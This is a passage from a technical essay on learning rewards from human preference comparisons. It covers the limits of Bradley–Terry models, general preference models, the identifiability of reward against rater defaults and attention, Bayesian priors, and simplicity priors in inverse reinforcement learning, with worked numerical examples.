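Their example has three responses. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. The cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.1. If the embedding separates all three, symmetry makes the best rewards equal, so the model predicts 50% for every comparison and loses 0.08 bits per comparison. If the embedding instead merges the first and third responses, the second beats one of them two thirds of the time and loses to the other equally often. Its average win rate against the merged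 pair is therefore 50%, and the best prediction is again 50% for every comparison. The loss is still 0.08 bits, but it has moved from one term to the other.

A finer embedding that keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one can represent every reward the coarser one can, so with unlimited data its lowest possible loss is no higher. Yet Dong and colleagues report that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size, on synthetic data and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi. Something other than the richer class of rewards must explain why larger embeddings often had higher loss.

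One candidate is a restriction in their theorem, which covers only rewards whose predicted choice probability for each pair is no further from 1/2 than the average choice probability for that pair under the embedding. A reward that meets this condition with a coarse embedding may violate it with a finer one, so the classes of rewards the theorem covers are not nested.

In the three-option reversal, the restriction on the reward determines whether separating A and B lowers the error. If the embedding merges them, the smallest total squared error in the log odds is 9ε². Separating them lowers it to 8.3ε² when the reward is free, but raises it to 13ε² under the restriction, which caps the gap between A and C at ε when the free fit needs 2.7ε. The theorem also gives lower bounds, and a lower bound that rises with the embedding doesn't show that the loss rises.

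The experiments have a different weakness. For the reward-model curves, Dong and colleagues fitted one reward to each group of indistinguishable responses by gradient descent with shrinking steps. The groups in the synthetic data are nested by construction, so the exact minimum loss could not have risen as the groups became finer. Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the rise, since they measured the loss against the same choice probabilities they fitted. Gradient descent probably stopped short of the minimum when there were more rewards to fit, though noise in the estimates may have contributed. For the DPO curves, they kept one language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group. They refitted nothing as the groups became finer, so the loss could rise.

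Their warning is right in another sense. In the three-option example, separating A from B improves the fit but makes the ranking worse, because the merged embedding ties them while the finer one puts B first. With limited data, a larger model may also overfit and predict new comparisons badly, which the argument about unlimited data doesn't rule out.

### Learning only the order

Sun and colleagues propose relaxing the objective, since a developer can pick the best response with any reward that orders responses correctly, even if it implies the wrong choice probabilities. Their analysis assumes that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger. Uneven attention breaks this assumption. In the reversal, people choose correctly less often when the gap is 2 (A against C) than when it is 1 (B against C).

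The majorities in that example are all still right, so the ranking that agrees with the most labels puts A first. But agreement is hard to optimise directly, so Sun and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict from a response alone whether it wins. With unlimited data and equally many comparisons of each pair, the classifier ranks responses by their overall win rates, as the Bradley–Terry fit does, so B comes first again.

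In more than 12,000 training runs, the classifiers did better than Bradley–Terry with noisy labels, while Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. However, the annotators were simulated. A separate reward model supplied the true rewards, and the probability of a correct label was a logistic function of the difference between the two true rewards, with the same multiplier for every pair. The labels therefore followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the runs compare how the methods handle noise but don't test how they perform when the model of human choice is wrong.

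### Dropping the scalar

A larger change is to stop giving each response a single number. The simplest way is to feed both responses into one network and train it to predict which one people prefer. This network can represent cyclic preferences, but comparing K responses with one another takes on the order of K² evaluations, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model, which gives each response a vector. With two numbers per response, (a, b), the log odds of choosing i over j are

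a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j.

Swapping the responses flips the sign, as it should. If b is the same constant for every response, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry with a as the reward, up to scale. But three vectors of equal length, spaced 120 degrees apart, produce a cycle in which each response beats the next by the same margin. With a length of about 0.9, they reproduce the two-thirds cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can fit any set of log odds if it has enough dimensions. In their tests, it predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing.

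The general model also rescues the three-option reversal. The vectors (0.2, −ε) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 5ε) for C give log odds of ε, ε and 5ε, just as observed. A beats both rivals and B beats C, which is the correct order. A language model trained to do as well as possible against any competitor would always answer A. (For the two-thirds cycle, where no response beats all the others, it would give each response a third of the time.)

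Representing a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it can take more dimensions than representing the cycle alone. In two dimensions, all the responses that a given response beats lie on one side of a line through the origin. Three responses in a cycle surround the origin, so no response can beat all three. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle whose members can't all be beaten by a single response. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, which lets the number of dimensions grow with the number of responses. To fix the problem, Huang, Li and colleagues add an ordinary scalar reward to the vector formula. They report consistent but small improvements on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, such as 1.23% with the language model Gemma-2B-it.

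Huang and colleagues describe the scalar component as capturing a consistent global ranking and the vectors as capturing local cycles. Treating the scalar as real quality and the vectors as a refinement brings the reversal back in the three-option example, because the scalar ranks B above A and only the vectors correct this.

General preference models return the right order in that example because the defaults are zero. When there is no default and people pay some attention to every pair, the log odds always have the same sign as the deliberative gap, so a model that reproduces people's choices also gets the direction of each comparison right. But it doesn't recover the size of the gaps. In the example, A beats B and C by the same margin in the log odds, even though its deliberative lead over C is twice its lead over B.

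With a default, most people can even choose the worse answer. In the drug comparison with a default of −0.2, only 47% chose the safer answer. A general preference model with unlimited data would predict exactly 47%, and a language model trained on its predictions would learn to give the dangerous answer.

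## Can the human model be learned together with the reward?

Developers can learn the human model together with the reward, but only if they limit in advance how people's choices may depart from their reward. If every pair of options can have its own default, any reward fits any set of choices, and no amount of data can identify the right one. Stricter human models let developers recover more of the reward, such as how it ranks the options or even how large the gaps in reward between them are, because these models rule out certain errors by assumption.

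### Why every reward fits

In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing option i over option j are

ℓ_ij = η_ij + β_ij(R\*_i − R\*_j).

Unlimited choices determine ℓ_ij for each pair that people compare, and nothing else. To explain the same choices with some other reward v, however absurd, pick any non-negative multipliers β_ij and set each default to

η_ij = ℓ_ij − β_ij(v_i − v_j).

Substituting this into the model gives η_ij + β_ij(v_i − v_j) = ℓ_ij, so the new explanation matches every observed choice probability exactly. This proves Xing's central result, that comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults.

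In the three-option reversal with ε = 0.3, people choose A over B 57% of the time, A over C 57% and B over C 82%. The true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, with no defaults. The table compares these with the opposite rewards, 0, 1 and 2, with every multiplier equal to 1.

| Comparison | Observed log odds | True reward: β × gap + default | Reversed reward: β × gap + default |
|---|---|---|---|
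| A over B | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 + 0 | 1 × (−1) + 1.3 |
| A over C | 0.3 | 0.15 × 2 + 0 | 1 × (−2) + 2.3 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 1.5 × 1 + 0 | 1 × (−1) + 2.5 |

Under the reversed reward, C is the best option and A wins only because people habitually favour it. A reward of zero for all three options also fits, with defaults equal to the log odds. These explanations have the same likelihood however many labels are collected. A larger reward model doesn't help, since even a small one can represent all three rewards.

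The reversed explanation has β = 1 throughout, so its freedom comes entirely from the defaults. Even if developers could measure people's attention perfectly, they still couldn't identify the reward unless something also limited the defaults. A model this flexible fits every possible set of choice shares, including cyclic ones, so a good fit is no evidence that the model is right.

Xing also gives a local version of the result, using Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood responds to small changes in the parameters. For one comparison with reward gap Δ and choice probability q, the information about (η, Δ, β) is the matrix

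q(1 − q) · g gᵀ, where g = (1, β, Δ).

The entries of g are the changes in the log odds per unit change in η, Δ and β. The matrix is built from this single vector, so its rank is one, and labels give information about only one combination of the three parameters, the log odds. In the drug comparison, where β = 0.02, Δ = 4 and η = 0, raising Δ by 1 and lowering η by 0.02 leaves the log odds at 0.08. Setting Δ to −4 and η to 0.16 also leaves them at 0.08, but makes the dangerous answer the better one. Collecting a thousand labels on this pair multiplies the matrix by a thousand and leaves its rank at one.

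Comparisons of other pairs can raise the rank if the pairs share parameters, because each pair then contributes a different vector. But if every pair has its own β and η, each new pair adds one equation and at least two unknowns.

### When the order survives

Without defaults, and with at least some attention to every pair, the majority is right in every comparison, so unlimited data still reveal which option in each compared pair is better. They don't reveal by how much. Xing shows that any reward v that agrees with the majorities fits the data, with multipliers

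β_ij = ℓ_ij / (v_i − v_j).

In the example, the reversed reward fails because it would need a multiplier of −0.3 for A and B. But rewards of 2, 1.99 and 0 fit with multipliers of 30, 0.15 and 0.75, and rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit with multipliers of 0.003, 0.003 and 1.5. The gap between A and B is 0.01 in the first case and 99 in the second. RLHF uses the size of the gap as well as the order. With a penalty weight τ of 1, a gap of 0.01 barely changes how often the language model gives A relative to B, while a gap of 99 practically eliminates B.

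Attention has to be positive for this to work. If it can be zero, an even split is compatible with any reward gap in either direction. The comparisons also have to cover the right pairs. If A beats both B and C but nobody compares B with C, the order of B and C can't be determined. But data can show that a model without defaults is wrong. For example, no reward fits if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

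Between these extremes, a developer could allow defaults but limit their size. If no default exceeds 0.5 in either direction and attention is positive, B must be better than C in the example, because a default alone can't account for log odds of 1.5. The order of A and B remains unknown, since a default alone could produce log odds of 0.3. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies a similar idea to people performing a task. It assumes that each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most a stated amount, and it recovers all rewards consistent with those bounds. Someone has to supply the bounds, though, and a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

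Other methods assume less about the shape of the human model. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, leaves open which function turns a reward gap into a choice probability. He trains the language model directly, without requiring the data to identify the underlying reward. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes recovering the true reward in this situation as "difficult, if not impossible", and uses only the direction of people's preferences.

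Learning the function that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities does not by itself account for uneven attention, because the same function applies to every pair. In the example, people choose A over B as often as they choose A over C. With a single increasing function, B and C must then have the same reward, yet 82% of people choose B over C, so no combination of rewards and such a function fits these choices. A method that uses only the majorities would still rank A first here, but a default strong enough to reverse a majority would make its ranking wrong.

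### Why counting equations is not enough

With 10 options there are 45 pairs, so comparisons supply 45 equations, one for each pair's log odds. Xing's unrestricted model has 99 unknowns (9 reward differences, 45 multipliers and 45 defaults), too many for 45 equations to determine. A human model with fewer than 45 unknowns would not necessarily solve this problem.

The neatly formatted wrong answer is a counterexample. There, β was the same for every comparison, and each option i had its own attraction b_i from its length or format. With 10 options and the reward scaled so that β = 1, only 18 differences are unknown, 9 in reward and 9 in attraction. But choices depend only on the sum βR\* + b, so the 45 equations determine only the 9 differences in that sum. Any other reward v gives the same choice probabilities if each option's attraction is βR\*_i + b_i − βv_i.

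Giving length a separate term in the model is not enough to remove its effect. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that an option's score can absorb any feature that never changes for that option, so separating the two requires an additional constraint. A developer could assume that length has no effect on deliberative reward, but that is false when an answer is longer because it contains more useful information. Screen position is easier to handle because developers can change it while keeping the options the same.

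### Learning which raters to trust

Developers can recover the gaps between rewards as well as their order if they know who gave each label and the raters differ in a simple way. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater s a single multiplier β_s and no default, so the rater's log odds of preferring i to j are β_s(r_i − r_j).

Suppose one rater's log odds are 0.45 for one pair and 0.90 for another, while a second rater's are 2.70 and 5.40. Both sets of log odds imply that the gap in the second pair is twice the gap in the first, because each rater's multiplier cancels from the ratio. If 25 raters each judge all 45 pairs of 10 options, there are 1,125 equations and 34 unknowns, one of which only sets the scale. These equations determine the reward up to a shift and a change of scale. The labels must identify the rater, since pooling choices from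 two such raters produced a non-zero cycle sum in the earlier example.

The reward's scale is usually a convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes it by requiring the weights in the reward to add up to one. If the fitted coefficients for two qualities are 1.2 and 0.4, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the total of 1.6 measures how decisively the person chooses. This identifies the weights and the decisiveness separately if the comparisons vary the qualities enough. The scale can still be wrong if a developer assumes a level of decisiveness without evidence. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) makes this point about players in competitive games, where assuming the wrong level biases the scale of the inferred rewards.

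Shejole and colleagues also allow negative multipliers, to represent raters who deliberately choose the worse option. This creates a more serious ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every multiplier leaves the choices unchanged. Requiring attention to be non-negative, as Xing does, removes this ambiguity, and so would knowing that one particular rater usually chooses the better option.

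Shejole and colleagues' algorithm alternates between updating the multipliers and updating the rewards. They prove that the likelihood rises until the algorithm reaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit, but this may not be the best fit overall. The algorithm outperformed the alternatives they tested, especially when many raters answered at random.

Giving each rater a single multiplier assumes that someone who readily spots a spelling mistake spots a wrong drug dose just as readily. Suppose instead that the multiplier is β_s · γ_ij, where γ_ij reflects how easy the pair is to judge. The log odds are then β_s · γ_ij(R\*_i − R\*_j). Raters who differ only in β_s reveal at most the product of γ_ij and the reward gap, so adding more of them doesn't distinguish a small, obvious difference in reward from a large one that is hard to spot.

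Shared biases cause a similar problem. In BARP, an earlier model that Shejole and colleagues review, each rater adds a personal bonus to the score of every option from a certain group. Raising the quality of every option in that group by 1 and lowering every rater's bonus by 1 leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Without a further constraint, comparing raters can show which of them are more biased toward the group, but the choices can't distinguish a bias that all raters share from a real difference in quality.

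### Any behaviour, any reward

Similar difficulties arise in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from how someone acts, such as the route a driver takes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

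For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof defines a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward is. The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the person's policy, so watching the person for longer gives no more information.

Someone who eats lunch at noon every day might want to eat at noon, might have no preferences and act purely from habit, or might hate eating at noon and always choose the worst available action. Armstrong and Mindermann show that general versions of these three explanations all fit any behaviour. They also argue that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

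Ruling out planners that ignore the reward, like the one in the theorem's proof, isn't enough to make the reward identifiable. In Xing's model, a person who ignores the reward has β = 0 and a default equal to the log odds. With β = 1, a person's choices do respond to reward, but every reward still fits as long as the defaults are free. This holds even though Xing's family of human models is far smaller than the set of all planners.

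The theorem also allows for harmless uncertainty about the human model. Economists often explain inconsistent choices by random shocks to what each option is worth at that moment, while in a common machine learning model, people deliberately randomise to some degree. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable conventions the two accounts give exactly the same behaviour for the same reward. A researcher can't tell from the data which account is true, but doesn't need to know in order to infer the reward. The uncertainty becomes harmful when different human models imply different rewards, a problem that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a foundational challenge shared by economics and machine learning.

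### Watching people in several environments

If the human model is known, observing someone in more than one environment can resolve ambiguity about the reward that remains after observing them in only one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies a person who acts repeatedly and chooses better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness λ. Each choice reflects both the action's immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to.

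For a fixed environment and policy, they prove that one can choose any values v(s) for the states and still find a reward that explains the behaviour:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes it, T gives the probability of each next state s′, and the discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The four probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers and leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the reward.

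A two-step example shows how a second environment helps. One action gives a reward of f now and g in the next period, while the alternative gives none. With λ = 1, the log odds of choosing the first action are f + γg. If γ = 0.9 and the log odds are 1.9, then f = 1 and g = 1 fit, but so do f = 1.9 and g = 0. If γ then drops to 0.5 for the same person, perhaps because the task is more likely to end early, and the log odds fall to 1.5, subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4g = 0.4, so g = 1 and f = 1.

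Cao and colleagues prove the general result that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if their discount factors, or the consequences of actions in them, differ enough to separate present reward from future value. They warn that the calculation can be unstable when the environments are too alike. If the discount factors in the example were 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in one of the log odds would change the estimate of g by 1.

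This method relies on knowing how the person chooses. Suppose the person in the example also has a default of 0.6 towards the first action in both environments. The log odds become 2.5 and 2.1, and a researcher who ignores the default infers the correct g = 1 but the wrong f = 1.6. If the default is 0.6 in the first environment and zero in the second, the log odds are 2.5 and 1.5, and the researcher infers g = 2.5 and f = 0.25, which are both wrong even though they fit the two equations perfectly.

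A default that stays the same across environments adds only one unknown. If it can change, each environment adds one equation and another unknown, so the number of unknowns never falls relative to the number of equations. Armstrong and Mindermann make the corresponding point about planners, that observing a person in many environments can resolve the familiar ambiguities about reward if the person is rational, but may not if the person has unknown biases.

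### Learning biases from behaviour

An early experiment tested whether modest assumptions could get around the impossibility result. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner and then inferred rewards through it. Simulated agents stood in for people and moved around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that had non-zero rewards. One agent planned optimally, five had biases such as looking only a few steps ahead or misjudging the risk of slipping, and six more were noisy versions of these agents.

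Shah and colleagues assumed that each agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This alone doesn't identify the reward, since an agent that maximises a reward behaves like one that minimises its negative. They therefore tried two methods, each with an additional assumption. The first assumed that the true rewards were known for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. It trained a planner on those tasks and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The second needed no known rewards but assumed that agents are close to optimal. It first trained the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

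They judged each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages over the 12 agents.

| How the method models the agent | Share of maximum true reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes optimal planning with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
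| Learns planner and reward together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and reward together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases thus worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but only with an assumption that tied behaviour to reward. Without the near-optimal start, the benefit almost disappeared. The version without this start was still better at predicting what agents would do. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 62% for the planner trained on known rewards. A developer choosing between them by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version that had learned almost nothing about the reward.

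(That version also earned the same 2.6% for all 12 agents. Perhaps its planner had learned to predict actions without using the reward, much like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.)

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results because the neural planner introduced errors. When the agent really was optimal, an exact planner obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. The exact planner did better for all six agents without noise, which supports their conclusion. But the learned planner did better for five of the six noisy agents, in one case by 91.4% to 8.7%, which shows that exact planning with the wrong human model can be much worse than approximate planning with a learned one.

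Later work suggests that the neural planner's errors were largely an engineering problem. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect behaviour from tasks with known rewards and train a network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, without modelling the planner. They report near-ceiling performance on Shah and colleagues' benchmark and extend the approach to simulated robot tasks in which the demonstrations can be arbitrarily bad.

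They also prove that with enough data the method makes the best possible prediction on average, given the behaviour it observes. But an unidentifiable reward remains unidentifiable. If two opposite rewards are equally common among the training tasks and lead to identical behaviour, the prediction that minimises squared error is their average, which is zero. The known rewards show which rewards usually accompany which behaviour, which helps only if the same relationship holds when the system is in use.

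Applying the same approach to comparisons would require pairs whose deliberative rewards are already known, and those may well be pairs that are easy to check. If people pay close attention to such pairs, a network trained on them will learn to infer a small difference in reward from an even split. It would then assign almost equal rewards to the two drug answers.

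## Can a prior settle what the comparisons leave open?

A prior can settle what the comparisons leave open, but the answer is then only as good as the prior. Bayes' rule shifts belief between two explanations only when they give the data different probabilities, and observationally equivalent explanations never do. A correct prior helps because it adds information that the labels lack. If the human model is false, though, enough comparisons will outweigh even a correct prior.

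### Odds that no label can change

Suppose 55% of people choose answer A over answer B, and there is no default. A "close" pair, with β = 1 and Δ = 0.2, explains this exactly as well as a "hidden" difference, with β = 0.1 and Δ = 2, since both give log odds of 0.2. Bayes' rule compares the two explanations as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(labels | close) / P(labels | hidden).

Each vote for A multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.55 and each vote for B by 0.45/0.45, so even a million labels leave the developer's starting odds unchanged. A developer who starts with 80% on "close" and 20% on "hidden" ends with the same probabilities and expects a gap of 0.56. Another who starts with those probabilities reversed expects a gap of 1.64, and sharing all their data would not bring the two estimates closer.

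The probability of a single explanation can still change a lot. A third explanation, "clear", with β = 1 and Δ = 1, predicts that 73% choose A. If the prior is 48% for "close", 12% for "hidden" and 40% for "clear", and 55 of the first 100 labels favour A, the probability of "clear" falls almost to zero and that of "hidden" rises from 12% to 20%. This happens because those labels are about 1,800 times as probable under either of the other explanations as under "clear". A developer who tracked only the probability of "hidden" might think a hidden difference had been found, when the labels had only ruled out an obvious one.

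Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, summarizes the general point as "no Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian analysis is always possible if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one, but the data then leave the distributions of some quantities unchanged. Improper priors can fail altogether. For example, if the prior gives equal weight to every possible reward gap and every possible default, without limit, the posterior never becomes a probability distribution, because the labels constrain only the sum η + βΔ and infinitely many equally weighted combinations remain.

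### What remains after unlimited labels

*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) gives a useful way to separate what the data contribute from what the prior contributes. It splits the prior into one part for the quantity that the data identify and another for the quantity of interest given the first. Here the data identify the log odds ℓ, and the quantity of interest is Δ, so

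p(Δ | labels) = ∫ p(Δ | ℓ) · p(ℓ | labels) dℓ.

The labels affect only the second factor. As they accumulate, that factor concentrates on the true log odds, and the posterior for Δ converges to p(Δ | ℓ), which the developer fixed before collecting any labels.

A developer might know that there is no default and that β lies between 0.1 and 1, and consider all reward gaps in some wide range equally likely. If the log odds are 0.2, the gap must lie between 0.2 and 2. The chance that it exceeds 1 depends on the prior for β. It is 30% if intervals of β of equal length are equally likely. If equal ratios are equally likely, so that β is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.2 and 0.4, the posterior for the gap is uniform from 0.2 to 2 and the chance is 56%. Both priors look neutral, but their answers would still differ with unlimited labels.

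*On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) describes an example from Moon and Schorfheide (2012) with the same outcome. The posterior stays uniform over an interval that doesn't shrink with more data, whereas an ordinary posterior narrows in proportion to 1/√n. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the limit more generally. The data determine the region of possible values, and the prior determines the probabilities within it.

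Developers could instead report the region itself. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) points out that this requires no prior on the quantity the data leave open. For discrete choices, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates on the correct region as data accumulate. In the 55% example, that region runs from 0.2 to 2, so A is better. If defaults of up to 0.5 in either direction are possible, it runs from −3 to 7, which shows the developer that A could be better or worse. The drawback is that RLHF needs one number to train on rather than a range.

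### What a correct prior is worth

None of this makes priors useless. Suppose β = 1, reward gaps follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s = 1, and defaults follow one with mean zero and standard deviation t. The defaults come from features of the answers, such as their format. If unlimited labels show that 73% of people choose A, the log odds are 1, and the expected reward gap is

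s² / (s² + t²).

| Standard deviation of defaults, t | Expected reward gap | Chance that A is actually worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 41% |

If the developer has the right value of t, these chances are accurate, so across many pairs with a 73% share, A will be worse in the stated fraction. Bradley–Terry estimates the gap as 1 in every row, so the prior improves on it, especially when defaults are large. But a developer who assumes t = 0.25 when t is actually 2 will be almost certain that A is better and will be wrong about 41% of these pairs.

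Even a large collection of pairs doesn't determine t. The log odds vary across pairs with variance s² + t², which is 5 whether s = 1 and t = 2 or s = 2 and t = 1. But at log odds of 1, the chance that A is worse is 41% under the first combination and 19% under the second. Cycle sums don't help either, because the defaults come from the answers themselves and so cancel around every loop of comparisons.

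A prior about the pattern of defaults can do better. If each pair has its own independent default, with mean zero and standard deviation t, defaults push an option up in some comparisons and down in others, and fitting one score per option averages them out. With β = 1, unlimited labels on every pair of N options and equal weight on each pair's log odds, the fitted gap between two options has a typical error of t√(2/N). For t = 1, that is 0.45 with 10 options and 0.14 with 100. The reward becomes recoverable because the prior rules out defaults that favour the same option in every comparison, which averaging can't remove. This assumption is reasonable for screen position if developers randomise it, but not for length or formatting.

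*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* notes that, at the extreme, a prior can restore identification by putting all its probability on a single point. Bradley–Terry does this by fixing every default at 0 and every multiplier at 1. This gives a definite answer, but that answer can be wrong if the fixed values are wrong.

### When the truth lies outside the model

If the prior gives the true account of people's choices a probability of zero, no label can raise it. The posterior then concentrates on the pseudo-true reward, the closest match to people's choices that the model allows. The reason is the same accounting of odds as before. Write D(r) for the average KL divergence between people's real choice probabilities and those that reward r implies. After n comparisons, the log of the odds of r against another reward r′ has changed by an average of

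n · [D(r′) − D(r)].

The prior contributes a fixed amount to the log odds, while the data's contribution grows with the number of comparisons. With enough comparisons, the posterior concentrates on the reward with the smaller divergence, even if the other is correct.

In Xing's three-option example, A is the best option, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. The table below gives the approximate posterior probability that A is better than B, given a typical dataset with ε = 0.4. It compares a developer who starts with no view about which is better with one who correctly favors A at odds of 99 to 1.

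| Labels on each pair | Starting at even odds | Starting at 99 to 1 for A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 53% |
| 2,000 | 0.07% | 6% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero |

The good prior delays the mistake until each pair has somewhat more than 1,000 labels. After that, the developer who began with the right answer becomes as sure of the wrong one as everybody else. The data eventually override a good prior here, although this effect is commonly cited as reassurance about bad priors in Bayesian methods. The posterior narrows as this happens, so the developer can't detect the mistake from its width.

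A human model flexible enough to include the truth avoids this false confidence. With such a model, however, the comparisons can't determine the reward on their own, so the developer's prior affects the result no matter how many comparisons are collected. This is better than false confidence, but the prior has to be justified on grounds other than the comparisons.

Learning can get more complicated when the learner chooses its own data. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study a person who repeatedly acts, observes the result and updates a possibly false model. They note that the person's actions sometimes never converge. An active learner that selects comparisons based on its current beliefs is in a similar situation, because each selection can shift the pseudo-true reward.

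Machine learning theorists use the term non-realizability for cases where the learner's set of hypotheses doesn't include the truth. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory for analysing reinforcement learning in such cases. But to distinguish a default from a preference, even a learner that copes well with an unfamiliar environment would need some rule connecting choices to deliberative reward.

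### Does simplicity pick out the right reward?

Developers might want a prior that assumes little about people. The natural candidate is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. The usual prior based on it halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length.

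Three degenerate pairs of planner and reward, which generalise the three accounts of someone's noon lunch, fit any policy at all:

- a planner that ignores its input and outputs the policy, together with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that same reward.

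The degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the policy can be. Applying a pair's planner to its reward produces the policy and takes very little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs consist of the policy plus a short wrapper. If the shortest program for someone's policy has a million bits, and the code for applying the planner and the code for the wrapper each take at most 100 bits, then every pair that fits needs at least 999,900 bits and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100.

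A separate argument concerns the sign of the reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

since the two minus signs cancel. Someone who wants to be healthy and goes about it fairly sensibly becomes someone who wants to be ill and goes about it with perfect perversity. The behaviour is identical, and the second description needs only a few more bits. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity fails to distinguish a reasonable reward from its exact opposite.

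They also argue that a pair people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must include the size of this bias and of hundreds of others. It must also define what counts as a bias, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

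This last step is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the earlier two results "semi-formal". The difficulty is that program length depends on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the intended pair as the single symbol 0 and make every other pair enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can carry out the operations that build the degenerate and negated pairs. The proofs are straightforward within such a language, but it remains an open question which languages are reasonable.

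A prior that penalises running time still favours the planner that ignores its input, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. It also favours the two pairs with greedy planners if planners can read the reward's code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere can still meet that requirement.

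### How strong are the replies?

The conjecture is the weakest step in the argument. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour does so by specifying what they want and how they go about getting it. That program already contains the intended pair, and each degenerate pair is the same program plus a wrapper, so a search through explanations in order of length would reach the intended pair first. The complexity of human biases doesn't refute this, because any program for the behaviour has to reproduce their effects on it.

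Armstrong and Mindermann can answer with their point about what counts as a bias. Paying more because of an irrelevant number is a mistake, while paying more for chocolate that tastes better isn't. If behaviour alone doesn't determine which habits are mistakes, the intended pair needs extra bits to record which ones are. But it needs few extra bits if the shortest program happens to be organised around goals and mistakes. Nobody has the shortest program for a human being, so the conjecture is unproven. It would be surprising, though, if the shortest program that reproduced a brain's behaviour were neatly divided into a reward and a planner.

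Another reply is that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and degenerate combinations exist there too, such as a law that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide in physics. The comparison is fair up to a point. For prediction, any short program that gets the events right will do, however its parts are labelled. But we need the right division to know what would have happened under other conditions, or to build a machine that pursues a person's reward without repeating the person's mistakes. Physicists can test a proposed division by setting up new initial conditions, whereas we can't give a person a new reward and watch the same planner work on it, at least not for the deep preferences that matter here.

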